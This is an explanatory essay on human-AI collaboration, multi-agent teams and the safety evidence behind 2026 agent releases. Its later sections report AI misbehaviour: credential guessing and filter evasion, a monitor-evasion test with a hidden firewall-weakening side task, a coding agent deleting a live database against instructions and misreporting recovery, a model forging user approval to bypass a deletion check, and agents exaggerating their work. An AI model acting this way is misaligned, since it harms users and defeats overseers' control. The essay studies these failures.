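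The negative figure for 2026 rests on only 171 results, because few studies tested the AI alone. Using the higher score in each experiment as the baseline also makes that baseline slightly too high, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from chance. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review.

These averages may be a poor guide to long projects, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those studies may have differed in other ways, and the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work. The evidence against having a person second-guess every answer from a better-performing AI is therefore stronger than the evidence against splitting a job into parts.

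### Sharing a workspace

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) studied longer joint work. They built a workspace where a person and an agent can edit the same document, see each other's changes and send messages at any time. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing a table of data and writing the "related work" section of a research paper. They compared this setup with an autonomous agent that worked from the initial request alone.

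In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with an agent based on GPT-4o. Users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. With 50 sessions per task, the uncertainty is about 10 to 13 percentage points either way. People may also favour a result they helped to make, and the autonomous agent never learned the preferences that came up in conversation. Learning those preferences is a large part of why people and agents work together, but a more detailed initial request might have closed some of the gap.

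Working together also takes time. In a separate experiment, a language model played the user and each pair had a limit of 30 steps. These are the results for travel plans with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column is the product of the two before it, so a missing plan counts as zero.

| Agent | Plans delivered | Average quality of delivered plans (0–1) | Quality with missing plans as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
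| Autonomous | 99% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Able to send messages and wait | 68% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Same, but first decides whether to act, send a message or wait | 94% | 0.68 | 0.64 |

This agent performed worse overall when it could talk to the user, unless it also had a separate step for deciding when to talk. With GPT-4o, it scored 0.52 without the ability to talk, 0.48 with it, and 0.49 with the extra step added, so by this measure collaboration was not worthwhile even with that step.

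Three of the researchers also read the sessions with real people and found communication failures in 65% of them, such as an agent working without telling the user what it was doing. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question. Professional travel planners and data analysts preferred the free-form version to one with turns in 70% of comparisons, which suggests that strict turn-taking is not the solution.

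Microsoft's Magentic-UI lets users edit the agent's plan before it starts, which moves more of the joint work to the beginning. *Magentic-UI* (2025) gives three hypotheses for why this should help: users know how they want the job done, they may plan better than the agent in some fields, and they can then monitor the work less closely. The third is doubtful, since agents can carry out a good plan badly and people often accept Magentic-UI's wrong answers.

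*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that ran the job and called on the person when it needed them. The study compared this with an ordinary assistant that used the same model, GPT-4o, but left the person in charge. Each of the 32 participants tried both versions, half of them planning trips and half writing story outlines. Tang and colleagues report better results when the agent led, and less effort for the people planning trips. The study is small and the model is old, but the finding fits the meta-analyses, in which people add least when they supervise an AI that is better than they are at the task.

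### Training a model to ask questions

Developers usually train a model to give replies that people rate highly, one reply at a time. This favours a complete-looking answer over a question, even when the request is vague. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for what happens afterwards. During training, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for a reply is the average, over several such continuations, of

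success at the task + a judge's rating of the interaction − a penalty for length

Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. A model might guess that the user wants punctuation removed and write the code at once, or it might ask whether to remove it. Asking is more useful if it leads to code that works as the user intended, even though guessing looks more helpful at first.

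The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared the trained model with the original and with a version whose instructions encouraged it to ask questions. On hard maths problems with a simulated user, the original solved 11.0%, the instructed version 12.5% and the best trained version 16.5%. When 201 people wrote documents with one of the three, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. People complained that the instructed version kept asking the same questions.

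The trained model also asked too often. In a test of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but it directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%. At these rates, the trained model chooses correctly between asking and answering more often than the original only if at least a third of questions are ambiguous. A group that writes precise requests would do better with the original, unless wrong guesses do much more harm than unnecessary questions.

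### When to ask, act or wait

Bansal and colleagues describe earlier research that settled such choices by weighing an agent's uncertainty about the user's goal against the costs and benefits of each action. A simple version of the rule compares three expected costs:

cost of acting now = q × L

cost of asking = A + r × L

cost of waiting = W + s × L

Here q is the chance that the planned action is wrong, and L is the loss if it is. A is the loss from interrupting someone, and W is the loss from the delay. The chance of a mistake falls to r if the person answers, or to s if the agent waits for information that will arrive anyway. The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

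Suppose the €1,800 order in May has a 20% chance of lacking approval, and a mistake would cost €300 in return fees and staff time. Asking the manager would take €5 worth of the manager's time. Waiting until Monday, when the manager will post a list of current spending limits, would cost €20. Either the manager's answer or the list would reduce the chance of a mistake to 2%.

- Acting costs 0.20 × €300 = €60.
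- Asking costs €5 + 0.02 × €300 = €11.
- Waiting costs €20 + 0.02 × €300 = €26.

The agent should ask. If nobody needed the supplies before Monday and the delay cost only €2, waiting would be cheapest, at €8.

The rule is only as good as the agent's estimate of q. Its note contained no reason for doubt, so in May the agent might have put q near zero and placed the order anyway. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a more careful method, KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues developed for robots. The robot asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. A technique called conformal prediction sets that threshold from past cases with known answers to keep the error rate under a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, which they may not after an unannounced change.

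The burden of asking also depends on how often the agent has asked before. People who see many prompts start approving them by reflex, so r rises with A. Zhu and colleagues advise agents to avoid non-urgent interruptions, and an agent could instead collect its non-urgent questions into one daily message.

Tang and colleagues give three reasons for an agent to call on a person: the person has an ability the agent lacks, information it lacks, or the authority to decide. An agent can weigh how much an ability or a piece of information is worth, but it should not decide whether to seek approval this way. If an order needs the manager's approval, the agent should ask even when it is almost certain of the answer.

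### Responsibility within a team of agents

Many jobs now go to several agents at once, and somebody has to be responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team's manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of the eight coders.

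The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

Teams put more weight on cost than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or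 even from tests of the same team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it after discovering this. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This drop may overstate the behaviours' effect, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

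The researchers then changed how the team worked. The table shows the average gain in sepsis cases caught, relative to the unchanged team. For comparison, the single agent's advantage was 24 points.

| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 13 (may be chance) |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15 |
| One coder as safety lead, who may edit any file | 26 |
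| Both the specification and the lead | 32 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, or having the coders report concerns to the manager. The lesson for assigning responsibility is to name one agent that answers for the whole result and can change any part of it. However, an agent that can edit everything can also do more damage. All the models also came from one company, and the researchers treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as correct, although a hospital might choose another.

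### When everyone has their own agent

The agents in that team at least worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when each user has a separate agent and the users share something limited. They compared teams of such agents, which could message each other, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The 77 scenarios covered four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

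| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4–16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with each patient's details spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen on time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

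In the fourth setting, agents arranged a group meal or trip for which one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger groups. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, several times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, so a group that looked only at total output could end up rewarding this behaviour.

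For the meals and trips, the request reached the agent that made the booking in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had read it before booking in only 47–67%. When the agent hadn't read it first, the group was much less likely to honour the request.

The remedies differed too. A lead agent helped with the computing budget, where nobody had been setting priorities, but not with bookings, because a lead can also book before reading its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 bookings with only the lead allowed to book, 47% succeeded, about the same as with no change (46%). A program that blocked the booking until the agent had read every message raised the success rate to 73%. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from relatives raised Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%.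 Separate agents can therefore work well, but only if someone has found out how they fail in that setting.

Agents that run on the same model can also get in each other's way by making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, a paper from November 2026, describes an experiment in which each agent in a group of nine could use one of two services or wait. A group finished all eight available jobs if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. Groups of OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini did much better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one.

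Suppose the five members of the sediment group each had an agent and shared one computing budget. They would need agreed priorities, a rule about who may stop another member's job, and a check that each agent has read its messages before it commits the group to anything. The lab manager would have to set the priorities, because the postdoc's agent has no authority to decide that a student's analysis can wait.

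## Were the conditions met before agents were released?

Companies released agents widely in 2026 without meeting the three conditions, and their own release rules did not require them to. Those rules mostly concern catastrophic harm, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The sediment group worries about more ordinary problems, such as its agent overspending or misreporting its work.

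### What the Fable 5.1 decision rested on

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic explains the decision in a system card for this model and in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers all the company's models.

Both rate "alignment risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions lead to a catastrophe. In its April risk update, Anthropic divides the question in two, because a model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed:

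P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

The company does not publish a number for either part. The April update also excludes deliberate misuse and "honest mistakes" from the rating. The sediment group's agent made an honest mistake in May when it followed an incomplete note, so an error of that kind would not count, however serious its consequences.

| Evidence | Main finding for Fable 5.1 | Part of the argument it supports |
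|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5, less than Mythos 5 | The model is unlikely to attempt serious harm |
| Internal readings | Problems like those in earlier models, such as knowing fabrication | The same |
| Limits on actions | Automatic checks stopped several attempts to get around restrictions | An attempt would probably fail |
| Monitoring of use | Attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses | Both |

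Assessments before release rely mostly on behavioural tests, and a bad result did not necessarily stop the release. In one test, Anthropic gave its models computer tasks behind a login screen but did not give them a password. All the models tried to obtain credentials in every run, for instance by guessing "admin123", and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. Some training tasks had rewarded this behaviour. Anthropic removed those tasks from future training but still released Mythos 5.1.

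The tests also cover little that is specific to long-term agents. They mostly examine the model itself rather than products such as Claude Code, but an agent's memory is usually part of the product. Anthropic also says its automated audit covers little of very long tasks or of several agents working together. The results therefore provide little evidence of how Fable 5.1 would behave after six months with the sediment group.

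Another set of tests measured whether the model could evade oversight if it tried. Anthropic told it to complete a harmful side task, such as weakening a firewall, without alerting a monitor. It succeeded about 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 14% with it. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, against the weaker monitor in use at its release. Anthropic concludes that the new model is not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight in place at its release. The 14% rate fits that conclusion, but the 22% rate is almost 50% higher than Mythos Preview's.

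The published internal readings all come from an early version of the model, so they cannot show that the released version is sound. They might still reveal a problem that later training failed to remove.

Limits on actions work only while they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path through which Mythos Preview ran without its biological safeguards for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

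Monitoring found no sign of long-term deception, but it mostly covered use inside Anthropic. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 100 cases per million responses. For customer use, the August report says only that the company's measures are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, though it also says a catastrophe is less likely from customer use than from internal use.

### From "very low" to "low"

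In April, Anthropic rated alignment risk for Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the summary of its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the rating as "low", then corrected it to "very low" on June 25. Anthropic repeated that assessment of Fable 5 in its July card for Opus 5.

The August report raised the rating to "low", and it stayed there for Fable 5.1. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. So the change was a response to incidents that the existing arguments had not accounted for, rather than to a new measurement of the model.

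Raising a rating because of uncertainty is cautious, but it did not prevent the release of Fable 5.1 the following month. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk remains low for the November model, but complains that such assessments "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes". Mowshowitz also asks what result would have triggered a stricter category for biological risks. The same question applies to alignment, since outsiders cannot predict which finding would make Anthropic delay a release.

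### Do any developers require the three conditions?

Anthropic comes closest to meeting the interpretability condition, because its recent system cards all include readings of the model's internals. But it has not published a standard for how well it must understand a model before releasing it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also relies mainly on capability thresholds, including some for misalignment. Neither framework makes release depend on whether people can explain a model's actions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Argon even though each company had found its model harder to monitor than earlier ones.

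Memory gets even less attention. The table of contents of the Fable 5.1 card lists no evaluation of how accurately an agent maintains its notes over time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 card does include a memory failure among its examples of the model's shortcomings. The model risked disrupting a meeting because it had not checked its memory, which contained a solution.

The Fable 5.1 card has no section on user trust either, although it contains information that would help users judge how far to trust the model. Anthropic's staff found that the model often states easily checked guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. Anthropic presents these faults as evidence that the model cannot replace its researchers, which counts as reassuring under the company's rules on automated AI research. The same faults should make a lab manager more cautious about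 believing an agent's progress report, but the card reports no test of whether users learn this caution.

### Outside assessors and what they can publish

Outsiders can check claims that a developer has an interest in making. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

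In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms differ in what assessors can see and who controls publication.

| Assessment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but did neither |
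| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the first of these relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's report, so they could test its reasoning but not look for evidence it left out. The newer terms are a clear improvement. Boero (2026), in the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company cannot block METR's conclusions.

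Redactions can still prevent readers from judging those conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main findings freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they must trust METR about what it contained.

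Outsiders have already found problems that Anthropic's tests missed. While testing Fable 5.1, one partner let the model send code to a compiler (a program that prepares code to run) outside the model's closed environment. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it was not supposed to reach. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught this and the more serious cybersecurity incidents, which its internal evaluations had missed.

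It also used a model, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the Fable 5.1 alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. Its review described the draft as accurate but noted some omissions, including gaps in the list of the audit's blind spots. This is a useful check for errors, but a model from the same developer is not an independent assessor.

Access also doesn't guarantee that an assessor studies what users need. Before Fable 5.1 was released, METR spent ten business days examining the model's ability to automate AI research. METR did not set out to verify that the model met any particular threshold or that customers could rely on its memory.

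### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most relevant legal duties, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. Such systems include AI used for hiring, education, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that performs safety functions in certain regulated products. The sediment group's calendar agent would normally fall outside this category, but the duties could apply if the group used it to rank job applicants.

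Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to make it transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations, but the article does not require anyone to understand the model's activations.

Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The last requirement is the legal rule closest to calibrated trust. But the Act does not set a maximum rate of overreliance, so a company could provide a warning and a stop button that people rarely use.

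These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, no agent released in 2026 had to meet them before release.

Developers of general-purpose models already have separate duties, including assessing systemic risks from the most powerful models. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for these duties and for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. That helps explain why its cards cover catastrophic risks at length but include little about everyday reliance.

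At the federal level, Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Congress has not made this a legal duty. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which has become law. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

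### Which condition would have prevented these failures?

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin told Replit's coding agent not to make further changes without permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Better long-term memory would not have helped, since the agent already had the instruction. A monitor that read the agent's activations might have detected the coming violation, but it would have prevented the deletion only if it could stop the command in time. If Lemkin had trusted the agent less, he might have kept it away from live data. Replit chose a simpler main remedy and began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

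More serious failures happened before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to a separate Anthropic post, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Blocking that connection would have prevented all three incidents, whatever the models' internal states.

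It would not have prevented a fourth incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A list of permitted targets, enforced by a separate program, would have been a better safeguard. Interpretability might have helped explain the behaviour. This matters because Anthropic attributes its own incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks.

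Within Anthropic, Fable 5.1 got around a check that required a user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. The model supplied a quotation, which the user had never written, asking it to bypass the limit on deletions. Readings of the model's internal states might show whether it deliberately forged the quotation or mistakenly believed the user had agreed. A check that took approval directly from the user would work in either case.

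The strongest case for interpretability comes from the August risk report. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, describes a Mythos 5 agent that had to extract data from a web page but was forbidden to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent split the address into pieces to evade it. In its written reasoning, the agent presented this as a harmless connection test, but a natural language autoencoder indicated that it was deliberately looking for a way around the rule. Interpretability corrected a misleading account in this case, but only after the agent had acted. Preventing the action would have required a stronger block on network access.

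Monitoring is also of little use if nobody acts on the results. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar cites an OpenAI report that one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication by models in late May but did not flag its significance.

### Gradual release or waiting

Supporters of gradual release argue that some evidence comes only from use. Anthropic says its alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, partly because staff had used the newer model less. A company can gather some of this evidence internally, but its engineers' experience is a poor guide to how a sediment researcher who has never supervised an agent would use one.

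The amount of supervised use needed depends on the stakes. The earlier rule for delegation allows an error rate of up to B/(B + L), where B is the benefit of a correct action and L the loss from a mistake. A run of n similar tasks without a mistake puts the rate below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. The agent therefore needs about

n = 3 × (1 + L/B)

successful tasks before it acts alone. With the earlier figures of €5 saved by arranging a meeting and €20 lost by a mistake, it needs 15. For a centrifuge, with €50 saved and €4,000 at risk, it needs 243, more than the group will ever buy. But if the supplier accepted returns for a €100 fee, the loss would be smaller and nine would be enough. Reversibility can do more than a long trial to make delegation reasonable.

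The count is reliable only if someone notices every mistake, and it starts over with each update. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a group that always used the newest version would have had to restart the count twice in five months. Gradual release works better if customers can keep a tested version, or if they narrow the agent's permissions after each update.

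The companies' current release stages follow a different principle. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but requires organisations to apply for Mythos. This can reduce misuse, but it leaves Fable users to decide how much to put at stake. They can connect the agent to a shared calendar or to a bank account, and they may have no record by which to judge it.

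The case for waiting is strongest when one failure could cause irreversible harm, because no number of successful trials makes such a failure acceptable. The developers' record also supports caution. In April, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It released a more capable model in June, and by September an audit had found that around half of its computer-use training environments encouraged cheating or made it possible.

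Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing such mistakes when it didn't have to. But disclosure helps only if it can change the next decision. A gradual release needs a rule, set in advance, for which findings will delay the next stage or lead to permissions being withdrawn, and the public documents do not provide a clear one.

If every agent had to wait for reliable interpretability, people would lose useful help with low-risk work, and nobody knows how long the wait would last. Some safeguards would take much less time to build, such as approvals that come directly from the user and permissions that expire on a fixed date. It is reasonable to let agents schedule meetings now, but to withhold spending authority until those safeguards work, and to keep agents away from actions that could cause severe, irreversible harm until there is much better evidence that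 the agents are safe.
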